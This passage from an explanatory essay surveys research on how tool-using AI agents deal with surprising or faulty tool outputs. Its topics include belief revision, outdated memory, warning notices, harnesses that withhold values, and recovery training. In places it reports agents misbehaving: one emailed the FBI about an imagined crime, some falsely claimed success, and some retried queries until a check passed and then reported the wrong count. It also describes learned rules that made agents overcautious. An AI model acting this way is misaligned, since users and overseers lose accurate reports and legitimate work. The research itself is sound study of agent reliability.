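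Observations in these environments are always true, so the agent is always right to believe them. With the €400 valve, the agent would learn from the second step that the reading contradicts its expectation, but not which of the two is wrong. The researchers acknowledge that noisy or ambiguous observations could make the agent's beliefs unstable.

### When tool evidence replaces a correct belief

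An agent that trusts its tools too much will sometimes abandon a correct answer. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares answers to multiple-choice questions with and without Python and Wikipedia. It estimates how strongly the model supported the correct answer before using a tool and how strongly the tool's evidence supported that answer. The table shows the results for Qwen3-Coder-30B.

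| Stronger support for the correct answer | Cases | Average change in its probability | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool's evidence, or equal | 70,591 | +22.7 points | 0.5% of cases |
| The model's own belief | 13,756 | −11.3 points | 15.2% of cases |

Tools therefore helped when belief in the correct answer was weak and hurt when it was strong. Part of the harm could be a statistical effect, because a high probability has more room to fall than to rise. To check this, the researchers shuffled the changes among the questions. In the second group, the probability of the correct answer fell from above 50% to below it in 15.3% of cases before shuffling, 6.1% after shuffling among all questions, and 10.2% after shuffling only among questions of similar difficulty.

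A model can switch from a right answer to a wrong one even when the tool's output is correct. One question asked how many ways there are to choose 82 items from 85. The model was at first 99% sure of the right option, which combined two equivalent expressions. Python confirmed that both equal 98,770, but the model then switched to an option that listed only that number, and was 99% sure of it.

Zhao and colleagues explain the pattern with log-odds, the logarithm of a probability divided by its complement. If η is the log-odds of the correct answer before the tool call and ν is the log-odds that the tool's evidence supports, the new value is

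ρ = η + λ(ν − η)

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that the model gives the tool. Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 90%, and the tool's evidence supports it at 70%. With a weight of one half, the probability drops to 82%, and any other positive weight lowers it too. The researchers prove that the best weight is zero whenever η is at least as high as the average log-odds that the tool would produce.

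The wording around the evidence also changed how much weight the model gave it. The researchers took cases in which a tool had misled a confident model and inserted the same misleading clue into different prompts. The model gave up its correct answer in 50% of cases when the prompt presented the clue as tool output, and in 19% when an instruction limited the clue's authority. Asking the model to reflect, which sounds like a safeguard, produced the highest rate, 69%.

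An agent can't apply the proof directly, because η depends on knowing which answer is correct. Zhao and colleagues therefore built a method called CASE, which uses the model's certainty instead. It generates one answer with tools and one without. For each, it looks at the probabilities *p* that the model assigns to the *n* options and calculates

*c* = 1 − *H* / log *n*,  where  *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

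The certainty *c* is 1 if the model puts all its probability on one option and 0 if the probability is spread evenly. In the simplest version, CASE picks the more certain answer. When it can generate more answers, CASE adds answers of whichever kind is losing the vote, to check whether the vote is right.

The simplest version of CASE was 3.8 percentage points more accurate than an earlier confidence-based method. When the answers produced with and without tools disagreed, CASE was right only 34% to 39% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 21% to 29% for the earlier method. CASE chose the answer produced without tools in 60% to 81% of the cases where only that answer was right, and the tool-assisted answer in 51% to 71% of the cases where only that one was right.

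### Why confidence becomes a poor guide

The answers to exam questions stay the same, so a confident model has a fair chance of still being right. A price can change after training while the model's confidence in the old one stays just as high. If the model was right to give a fact a probability *c* when its training data ended, and such facts have a chance *h* of changing each month, then after *m* months the fact is still true with probability

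*c*(1 − *h*)ᵐ

The table starts from 99% confidence. It assumes that the chance of a change is the same every month and that no fact changes back.

| Chance of a change per month | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| 1% | 93% | 88% | 78% |
| 5% | 73% | 53% | 29% |

Choosing the more certain answer can therefore lead to a serious error. Suppose an agent is considering four possible prices for a valve. From memory, it gives €40 a probability of 97% and each of the others 1%, for a certainty of 0.88. After calling the price tool, it gives €400 a probability of 70% and each of the others 10%, for a certainty of 0.32. CASE would choose €40. But if the memory is two years old and such prices have a 5% chance of changing each month, €40 has only a 28% chance of still being right, even before the agent considers the tool's reading.

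The agent should be less confident in a belief the older it is and the faster that kind of fact changes. It can trust its memory of a valve's thread standard for longer than its memory of the price. Zhao and colleagues did not test questions whose answers had changed, so their results don't measure how misleading confidence is in such cases. Even on their fixed questions, the model's confidence was a poor guide to its errors. Among wrong tool-assisted answers where the evidence was irrelevant or contradicted the answer, the model gave 98% of them a probability of at least 80%.

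### When the world changes during a task

Beliefs can also go out of date within a single task. In *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the environment changes while the agent is working. For example, flight prices change after the agent has chosen the cheapest ticket. Claude Opus 4.6 did best among the models from outside developers, completing 35.4% of the 227 tasks. The researchers also tested four of the models without the changes, and all four did better.

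The researchers compared successful and failed runs and found three recurring problems. Agents kept following a plan that the change had made impossible, adapted to the change without checking whether the new plan met the goal, or misread the cause of a problem. In one run, an agent mistook a regulatory restriction for a technical failure and tried to recover from it. The researchers didn't report how often each problem occurred.

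*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) reports an extreme example of a misread cause, in which a language model runs a simulated vending machine business. In one run, the agent decided that the business had closed, but its account continued to lose money. It wrote to the FBI to report "an ongoing automated cyber financial crime" through a compromised system. In later messages, it declared the business dead and its existence metaphysically impossible. The agent should have inferred from the charges that the business was still open, but it treated them as evidence of a crime.

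*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can work out what has changed. A hidden rule determines the best action in each case, such as how strongly to intervene in a factory process. Agents can try out invented cases to learn the rule. Partway through, the rule changes without notice, so that one factor is different and another has the opposite effect. The recognition score combines the share of real changes that an agent identifies with the share of its claimed changes that are real.

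| Model | Decision score | Earlier tests repeated after the change | Recognition of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3% | 10.3 | 63.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 7.0 | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9% | 16.0 | 44.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 5.5 | 25.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 0.7 | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1% | 0.2 | 6.3% |

Repeating an earlier test is a good way to detect a change, since a different result for the same case shows that the rule has changed. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash repeated the most tests and still recognised changes less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the rule did not change, the eight models' average decision score was 6.2 points higher. The weakest models gained less than a point because they had hardly learned the first rule.

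An agent also has to keep its beliefs when nothing relevant has changed. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured both this ability and the ability to revise beliefs in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* In one task, a model receives instrument readings from an electrical circuit and lists the faults that could explain them. Some later readings add nothing new, so the list should stay the same. Other times, a correction replaces an earlier reading, so the list should change. A model fails a test if it gets any of three attempts wrong.

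| Qwen3.5-9B | Failed to keep a correct list | Failed to revise the list |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 43% | 63% |
| Prompt with instructions for tracking evidence | 47% | 64% |
| After reinforcement learning on this task | 12% | 16% |

The same model was therefore too quick to revise its conclusions in some cases and too slow in others. Making it more or less likely to revise them in every case would probably reduce one error and increase the other, but training on both kinds of case reduced both errors. But the task labelled every correction, so the model never had to determine whether a surprising reading was faulty.

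None of these studies or the earlier fault experiments puts real changes and tool faults behind the same surprising value.

### When a tool breaks or recovers

An agent's opinion of a tool can also go out of date. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave agents three groups of tools that did the same job, only one of which worked at a time. The working group could change without warning during a 90-turn session. Calls to the other groups returned a failure message, so the change was easier to detect than a silent fault.

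The table shows how often agents used none of the working tools after a switch to a group that had never worked before. The added instruction was to reuse the tool that had last succeeded and to switch groups after a failure.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 18% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 36% | 0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 34% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 61% | 52% |

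Without the instruction, GPT-5.5 often called several groups in the same turn, which let it complete most tasks without working out which group was reliable. The instruction solved the problem for two models but barely helped Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and MiMo-V2.5 did worse with it. These results come from only 16 runs per model with the ordinary prompt and 8 with the instruction.

The test also included tools that had worked, failed and then recovered. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used none of the working tools in 25% of turns after such a recovery, compared with 6% when the same group of tools had worked throughout. GPT-5.5 and MiMo-V2.5 always included the recovered tools.

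### When misplaced blame becomes a rule

Some agents save lessons from past tasks as written rules, so a wrong diagnosis can affect later work. *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when these lessons are drawn from incomplete records. The agent did its tasks normally and received the correct scores. The researchers then deleted about a quarter of the characters from its notes and tool outputs before a model reviewed the record and proposed new rules.

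On spreadsheet tasks, 63% of these reviews mentioned garbled or truncated output, compared with 7% for intact records. On another set of tasks, the figures were 79% and 13%. The reviews were right that text was missing, but the damage happened after the task had ended and couldn't have caused a failure. In one example, the agent had failed for another reason, but the review blamed garbled output and stored a rule about whether tool output can be trusted. Such a rule can't help with the original mistake and teaches the agent to doubt tools that worked.

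Learning from damaged records also led to worse later performance than learning from intact ones. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a learning method called ACE, the agent scored 79.6% on new spreadsheet tasks without stored rules, 90.0% with rules from intact records, and 83.3% with rules from damaged records. The rules of distrust may not have caused the difference, because the deleted text could also have contained useful lessons.

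The study's more direct examples of what defensive rules do come from agents that learned among irrelevant files and worksheets. One agent stored a rule to treat any worksheet the task didn't name as a distraction and leave it alone. On a later task with no distractions, it worked out the correct value but put it in a spare column instead of the main data. There were 11 such failures with the same stored rules, all on tasks the agent could solve with no rules or with rules learned without distractions. In 7 of them, the agent had consulted a rule that showed traces of the distractions. Yu and colleagues caution that they would have to remove each rule and repeat the task to show that the rule caused the failure.

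Other rules required agents to list and check everything before acting, which uses up steps even when there is nothing to find. In one comparison on tasks without distractions, an agent with such rules ran out of steps in 6 of 50 tasks, compared with 3 for an agent with rules from clean learning.

The purchasing agent could learn a similar lesson from a single misplaced decimal point. If it stores the rule that the price tool sometimes shows prices ten times too high, it may keep applying that rule after someone fixes the tool. Then, when the foundry closes and the valve really does cost €400, the agent will divide the price by ten and order as usual.

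## From suspicion to action

When a reading looks wrong, the agent or its designer still has to decide what to do with it. In one experiment below, the agent reported a count in 77.4% of the runs where a reviewing model had flagged it as suspect. A designer can add a warning and leave the choice to the agent, tell the agent that it may decline to answer, or have the harness remove the value before the agent can use it.

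### Warnings that list other tools

Panthi and Abdelfattah chose to have their program issue warnings. It first reads records of fault-free runs and keeps every rule that all the recorded results obey. Some of these rules cover which fields a tool always returns and what type each one has, and others are more specific.

| Learned rule | Fault-free examples needed | Result that would break it |
|---|---|---|
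| A field repeats something from the request | 2 | The agent asks about one flight and gets another flight's number |
| One date never falls after another | 2 | A parcel's arrival date comes before its dispatch date |
| A number is always positive | 3 | A price of −€40 |
| A label comes from a short list | 4 | A currency code that no earlier result contained |
| Two numbers lie on a straight line | 4 | A subtotal that doesn't fit the number of items |

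The program then checks each new result. A result that follows the rules reaches the agent unchanged. If a result breaks a rule, the agent still receives it, along with a notice that lists the broken rule, the expected and actual values, and the tools that could supply the same information. In one case, a temperature had arrived as text instead of a whole number, and the notice listed the original weather tool and one alternative. The agent can ignore the notice.

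The main test used 80 hard tasks from ToolMaze, the benchmark of multi-step tasks with broken tools, each with a silent fault.

| Model | Tasks completed without notices | With notices |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 14 of 80 | 27 of 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13 of 80 | 23 of 80 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 3 of 80 | 15 of 80 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 5 of 80 | 25 of 80 |
| All four | 10.9% | 28.1% |

In a separate run, a fifth model, MiniMax M3, completed 5 tasks without notices and 20 with them. All the agents already had ToolMaze's standard prompt, which includes a warning that tools may fail and an instruction to inspect what they return, so the notices helped beyond this general advice. They also helped when the two DeepSeek models had room to reason at length, raising the share of tasks completed from 17% to 34%.

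After a notice, the agent next called one of the listed alternatives in 48.6% of cases, another tool in 33.5%, and the same tool again in 14.0%. In the remaining 3.9%, it made no further calls.

To find out which part of the notice helped, Panthi and Abdelfattah ran the DeepSeek models on 57 other tasks. The models completed 25% of tasks with no caution, 26% with a general caution attached to every tool result, and 38% with both the caution and the list of tools, so the gain depended on the list. In another comparison, a notice that named the broken rule did no better than a general caution with the same list, although that test could easily have missed a difference of less than about 18 points.

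So not knowing what to do next seems to have been a bigger problem for these agents than a lack of suspicion. None of ToolMaze's 270 tool descriptions lists another tool that does the same job, so the list gave the agents information they would otherwise have had to work out. The researchers could build it from the benchmark's files. For a purchasing agent, somebody would have to compile such a list and leave out any price service that copies the same feed.

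The notices helped much less when agents could finish the task despite the fault. In a simulated shop, an impossible order status stopped most runs, and notices raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's completions from 6 to 20 out of 50. When the fault made a payment not match the item prices, the model completed 35 of 50 tasks with or without notices. Nine tasks were completed only with notices, and another nine only without them.

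The detector also has to recognise the fault. In the test using faults modelled on Wu's incidents and written by someone who had not seen the detector's rules, detection fell to about 46%, and to 22% for corruption inside plausible text. The detector caught 16 of 20 results with values in the wrong fields, but only 6 of 20 error pages that arrived as ordinary content, and none of 16 results with part of their data missing.

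For these faults, notices made no difference to completion, but completion was a poor measure of harm. Without notices, a corrupted value reached a later tool call or the final answer in 27 of the 122 runs where the researchers could trace it, and 17 of those 27 still counted as successes. A purchasing agent could similarly place the right order but report the wrong price.

### Permission and enforcement

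Dip and colleagues compared all three designs. Their agents had to count how many of a catalogue's 400 records matched two or three conditions, but the catalogue returned plausible wrong counts. Each fault lasted for the whole run, so asking again didn't help. The harness checked every count against the count identity described earlier. The table shows the percentage of faulty runs that ended in a wrong answer.

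| Model | No guard | Warning | Warning and permission to abstain | Harness withholds the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open models, average | 74.0 | 70.1 | 18.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4 | 11.3 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3 | 53.9 | 35.9 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0 | 63.2 | 45.1 | 1.4 |

The agents noticed at least some of the warnings but still answered with a number, as the question asked. In an earlier version of the test, their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning.

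A short addition to the prompt, allowing models to answer that the count cannot be determined, changed this for many of them, but the effect was uneven. With both the warning and the permission, the seven open models ranged from 0% to 59% wrong. Permission without a check barely helped, leaving 73.3% of answers wrong, because an agent with no evidence against a count has no reason to decline to give it.

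Enforcement also needs evidence. A judge model reviewed each count, and the harness blocked any count the judge classified as suspect. When the judge saw only the request and the response, 70.8% of answers were still wrong. When it also saw the results of the harness's extra queries, 6.1% were wrong. When the judge had the same evidence but could only advise, 71.2% were wrong, and agents in that setting reported 77.4% of the flagged counts.

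The researchers' harness, SilentGuard, doesn't use a judge. If a count doesn't satisfy the identity, the harness repeats the call once. After a second failure, it deletes the count from the response and tells the agent to query in a different way or say that the count can't be determined. It then accepts an answer only if the number comes from a query that passed the check. After two rejected answers, the harness itself replies that the count is unknown.

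Deleting the failed count matters. When the harness applied the same rule to answers but left the failed count visible, 8.8% of the open models' answers were wrong, as were 24.8% of the worst model's. In about half of these cases, the agent had kept trying other queries until the harness accepted one, then reported that query's count, which wasn't the number the user wanted.

### What withholding costs

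The error rate alone makes this design look better than it is, because an agent that never answers is never wrong. Under lasting faults, the open models' correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4% with SilentGuard, and nearly all the rest became "unknown". Dip and colleagues therefore combined the results of faulty and fault-free runs to estimate what users would see at different fault rates. If a quarter of tasks involve a fault, the estimated results for 100 tasks are roughly as follows.

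| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| SilentGuard | 65 | 2 | 33 |

At an answer rate of 67%, 23 more tasks go without an answer, but about 20 of those would have had a wrong one. At a more ordinary fault rate, the harness prevents fewer wrong answers and loses fewer right ones. If 1% of tasks involve a fault, in 1,000 tasks it prevents about seven wrong answers on the faulty tasks and loses one or two right ones.

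These figures apply to faults that the count identity can detect. After finalizing the design, the researchers wrote six new fault types and ran the harness on them without a model. Wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%, and correct ones fell from 38.9% to 19.0%.

On real services, agents sometimes recovered the right answer instead of giving up. The researchers gave agents documentation for nine public research APIs with one filter name slightly wrong. Without a guard, 89.8% of the open models' answers were wrong and 3.5% were right. With SilentGuard, 21.3% were wrong and 69.5% were right. The harness compared each request with the API's published list of parameters, rejected the unknown name and showed the agent the permitted ones. This check alone did as well as the full SilentGuard, and the count identity did not contribute to the improvement.

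The message helped most when it contained the solution. On five of the services, the list included the right filter name, and at most 6% of answers stayed wrong. On the other four, the filter belongs inside a longer search string that the list doesn't explain, and 29% to 57% stayed wrong. In a further test, the documentation gave the right filter name but the wrong date format. SilentGuard reduced wrong answers from 97.1% to 20.0%, but only 2.9% of answers were right, because the agent wasn't told which format to use. This fits the ToolMaze results, where agents recovered when the notice included what to try next.

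A harness could also try to correct the suspect value. Dip and colleagues tested a version that recomputed a failed count another way. On the faults it was built for, 57.3% of answers were right and only 3.0% were wrong. On the 216 tasks with new types of fault, it returned 49 wrong counts marked as verified, which a user couldn't tell from correct ones. For the valve, a similar repair would divide the price by ten whenever it came back ten times higher. That would correct a slipped decimal point, but it would also hide a real tenfold rise.

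### When a harness may withhold

Withholding is safe only if the check rarely fails on a correct result. SilentGuard treats an exact invariant, such as the count identity, as having no false alarms, and withholds the value when it fails. For a learned rule that has held on *n* fault-free examples, it estimates the false-alarm rate as

α̂ = 1 / (*n* + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession. If every possible false-alarm rate is equally likely beforehand, the average estimate after *n* passes and no failures is 1/(*n* + 2). The harness withholds the value if α̂ is at most 1%, and otherwise shows it with a warning. A rule about order statuses based on four examples has an estimated rate of 17%, so it can only trigger a warning. It would need 98 examples for the harness to withhold a value.

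No learned rule in the experiments reached that point. The best-supported one had held on 52 examples, for an estimate of 1.85%, so the harness always warned. In a separate trial on 80 ToolMaze tasks, the researchers made it withhold on learned rules anyway, and agents completed 32.1% of tasks instead of 33.5%. But ToolMaze simulates only faults, so the trial couldn't measure how often a rule would hide a real change.

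An agent that checks prices every day would soon collect 98 examples. Suppose it learns the rule that the valve costs between €32 and €48. The 1,000 readings assumed earlier include 10 real changes, 2 changed sources and 8 malfunctions. Suppose 3 of the real changes, 1 of the changed sources and 6 of the malfunctions break the rule. Only 3 of the 990 correct readings then break it, a rate of 0.3%, which is well below the cut-off. Yet 3 of the 10 readings that the rule catches are real changes. Repeating the call makes this proportion worse. If 4 of the 6 malfunctions are momentary, they pass on the second attempt, and 3 of the 6 readings that the harness withholds are real changes.

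The estimate also assumes that each new reading is like the earlier ones and fails independently of them. A real change breaks this assumption, because once the valve costs €400, every later correct reading fails too. With one such change per 333 readings, there is a 74% chance that none occurs in the rule's first 98 readings and the rule is therefore allowed to withhold readings. If someone then takes 30 readings to notice a change and update the rule, the harness withholds about 8% of all correct readings in the long run, not 1%. Ninety-eight readings of an unchanged price are good evidence about the tool's ordinary noise but almost no evidence about how the rule behaves when the price changes.

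For this purpose, it would be better to count the known real changes that the rule has held through. If it has held through three, the same formula gives 1/5, or 20%, and the harness should only warn. In the turtle nest study, Gupchup and colleagues similarly wanted every fault detector tested on data that contain real events.

Exact and learned rules are easy to confuse because both may look like arithmetic. Suppose the harness learns that the total is always 1.2 times the price. When the sales tax rises from 20% to 21%, the learned rule fails on every correct reply, while the exact rule that price plus tax equals the total still holds. Even checks that count as exact can depend on something that changes. If a service adds a filter and the harness has an old copy of its parameter list, the harness will reject a valid request that uses the filter.

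Withholding a correct figure of €400 does less harm than replacing it with €40, as long as the agent doesn't fill the gap from memory. The harness prevents this for counts by rejecting any number that hasn't passed the check. For a purchase, it would also have to hold back the order.

### Training models to recover

Another approach is to change the model. Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025), in *PALADIN*, fine-tuned four open models on more than 50,000 records of tool use, about 80% of which contained a failure and a recovery. GPT-5 wrote the recoveries using a catalogue of common errors. When the trained model meets an error in use, the system also finds the most similar of about 55 stored examples and applies its remedy. For a server error, for example, the model should retry with growing pauses and report the failure after three or four attempts. If it lacks permission, it should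 stop at once and say so.

Gemma 3 12B, one of the four models, recovered from 23.75% of failures before training and 89.68% with the full system. Without the stored examples, the trained model recovered from 61.4%. False claims of success fell from 71% of failures to about 17%. The tools were simulated, and GPT-5 both wrote the training data and did the grading, so the figures may reflect GPT-5's idea of a good recovery. The paper's recovery rates for unfamiliar errors are the same, after rounding, as those in its main test, so they are hard to treat as separate evidence.

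Other work supports the claim that models can learn to recover. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) trained a computer-use model on 8,577 verified recoveries, and its recovery rate rose from 19.9% to 35.2%. An equal amount of training on successful runs from the same tasks raised it only to 23.6%, so the larger gain required examples of mistakes and their repairs. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO*, turned a model's own failed tool calls into new training cases during reinforcement learning and raised Qwen3-8B's recovery rate by 5.7 points.

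Most of this training deals with explicit errors. In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report results for silent faults separately. They gave Qwen3-4B notes about which tools can replace each other and how often recovery had worked after each type of error, then added reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of tasks passed.

| Fault | Original model | With notes | With notes and training |
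|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 12.4 | 32.5 | 38.1 |
| Server error | 6.2 | 31.2 | 34.8 |
| Part of the data missing | 20.6 | 29.1 | 33.6 |
| Out-of-date value | 28.9 | 31.6 | 37.0 |
| Wrong value | 33.8 | 29.2 | 39.8 |

The notes helped a lot with timeouts and server errors but hardly at all with out-of-date values. When the value was wrong, the model did worse with the notes than without them. That makes sense, since a model can't use a note about what to do after an error if it hasn't recognised the error. Training added 10.5 points for wrong values, though this result comes from a single training run.

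The training in that experiment included tasks that were impossible because every useful tool was blocked, but a model earned no extra reward for stopping and saying so. The researchers left this reward out to avoid teaching the model to give up too early, and they don't claim that it learned when to stop. A purchasing agent trained this way would get no extra reward for saying that it couldn't establish the price.

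Dip and colleagues trained a small model, Phi-4-mini, to decline when the harness showed it a failed check. On types of fault outside its training, wrong answers fell from 73.3% to 6.7%. A version trained to repair the count was still wrong 45.3% of the time. The model can decline knowing only that a check failed, but the right repair depends on the kind of fault that caused the failure. The trained model still needed the harness's check, so this training doesn't replace a detector.

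### Finding the cause by replay

After a failure, an investigator can rerun the episode, changing one component at a time. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) do this in *CARE* for customer-service agents at a food-delivery company. Once a review has confirmed a failure, they replay it where possible with a different model, different instructions, or a different tool or harness. Only failures caused by the model become training data. Wrong instructions are revised and broken tools are repaired. Training on those other failures might teach the model to work around a fault that will later disappear, like the agent that goes on dividing by ten.

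If replay can't isolate the cause, the case keeps the label "multi-cause or unknown". Over five rounds of this process, the share of conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. That drop reflects the whole system, including its retraining, so it doesn't show how much replay contributed.

Suppose the purchasing agent dismissed the €400 price, ordered ten units and received a hundred valves. An investigator replays the order with another model, and it makes the same mistake. With the original model, the agent orders one box if the prompt includes an instruction to confirm the pack size. It also orders one box if the prompt is unchanged but the tool description includes "price per box of ten". Either correction would have prevented the mistake, so the evidence points to the instructions and the tool description together more than to the model.

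Replaying the agent can't show whether the €400 figure was true, because each run starts from the same recorded reply. To test the tool, the investigator needs the supplier record it read and the earlier version of the program. If the old version returns €40 from that record and the new one returns €400, the change came from the program. If both return €400, the tool is passing on the figure in the supplier's record, and someone still has to check whether the record is right.

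### Reporting a cause that stays unknown

The agent must often report before anyone can investigate. Jiang and colleagues usefully limit corrections of a model's past answers to what the agent could have known at the time. In their example, a status tool returned "not picked up", and the agent told the customer that the food was still being prepared. The corrected answer drops that claim, but it can't instead use an order status that became visible only later.

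The same rule excludes several other reports about the valve. "The price has risen to €400" and "the price tool is broken" both name a cause that the agent hasn't established. "No price is available" omits that the tool returned one. ToolMaze's standard prompt includes an example report in which a task stops because "the pricing tool returned corrupted data after retry", but an agent that knows only that a price is surprising shouldn't call it corrupted.

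Suppose the agent has repeated the call and looked up the gasket and the pump, and the sales desk is closed. It could write to the buyer:

> The price tool returned €400 for the valve at 9:00 and again at 10:00, but €40 on Monday. Prices for two other products look normal. The supplier may now quote boxes of ten, the valve's record may be wrong, or the price may have risen. I have not placed the order. Could you ask the supplier how many valves come in one unit and what a unit costs?

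In its report, the agent separates what it saw from what it suspects, and lists what it has already checked so that the buyer doesn't repeat the work. It also asks the two questions whose answers together distinguish between the remaining causes, unless the salesperson is reading from the same faulty record.

The agent shouldn't include the probabilities from the earlier tables in such a report unless it has measured them. It can write "Probably a box of ten, because this supplier has changed pack sizes before," which gives the buyer a reason they can evaluate. A figure of 89% would look like a measurement, but it rests on guesses about how often suppliers change their units.

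If the order can't wait, the agent should also report what it will do if nobody replies and what that could cost. On the earlier figures, ordering one "box" has the lower expected cost, but it leaves the company nine valves short if the €400 was for a single valve. Buying ten from the rival costs at most €300 more than necessary, whichever cause is right, so a buyer who doesn't trust the probabilities may prefer it.

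A harness that withholds the price from the agent should still pass it to the buyer, marked as unverified. The experiments give a good reason to keep failed values from the agent, which tends to use them. But if the harness deletes the €400 and reports only that the price failed a check, the buyer never learns that the valve may now cost ten times as much.

The agent's notes should also leave the question open. Jiang and colleagues do this when they collect examples to improve the model that screens conversations for failures, counting inconclusive cases neither as failures nor as acceptable behaviour. The purchasing agent can store the date, the two readings and the words "cause unknown", and replace them when the supplier answers. Until then, it has no grounds for a rule that the price tool shows prices ten times too high.
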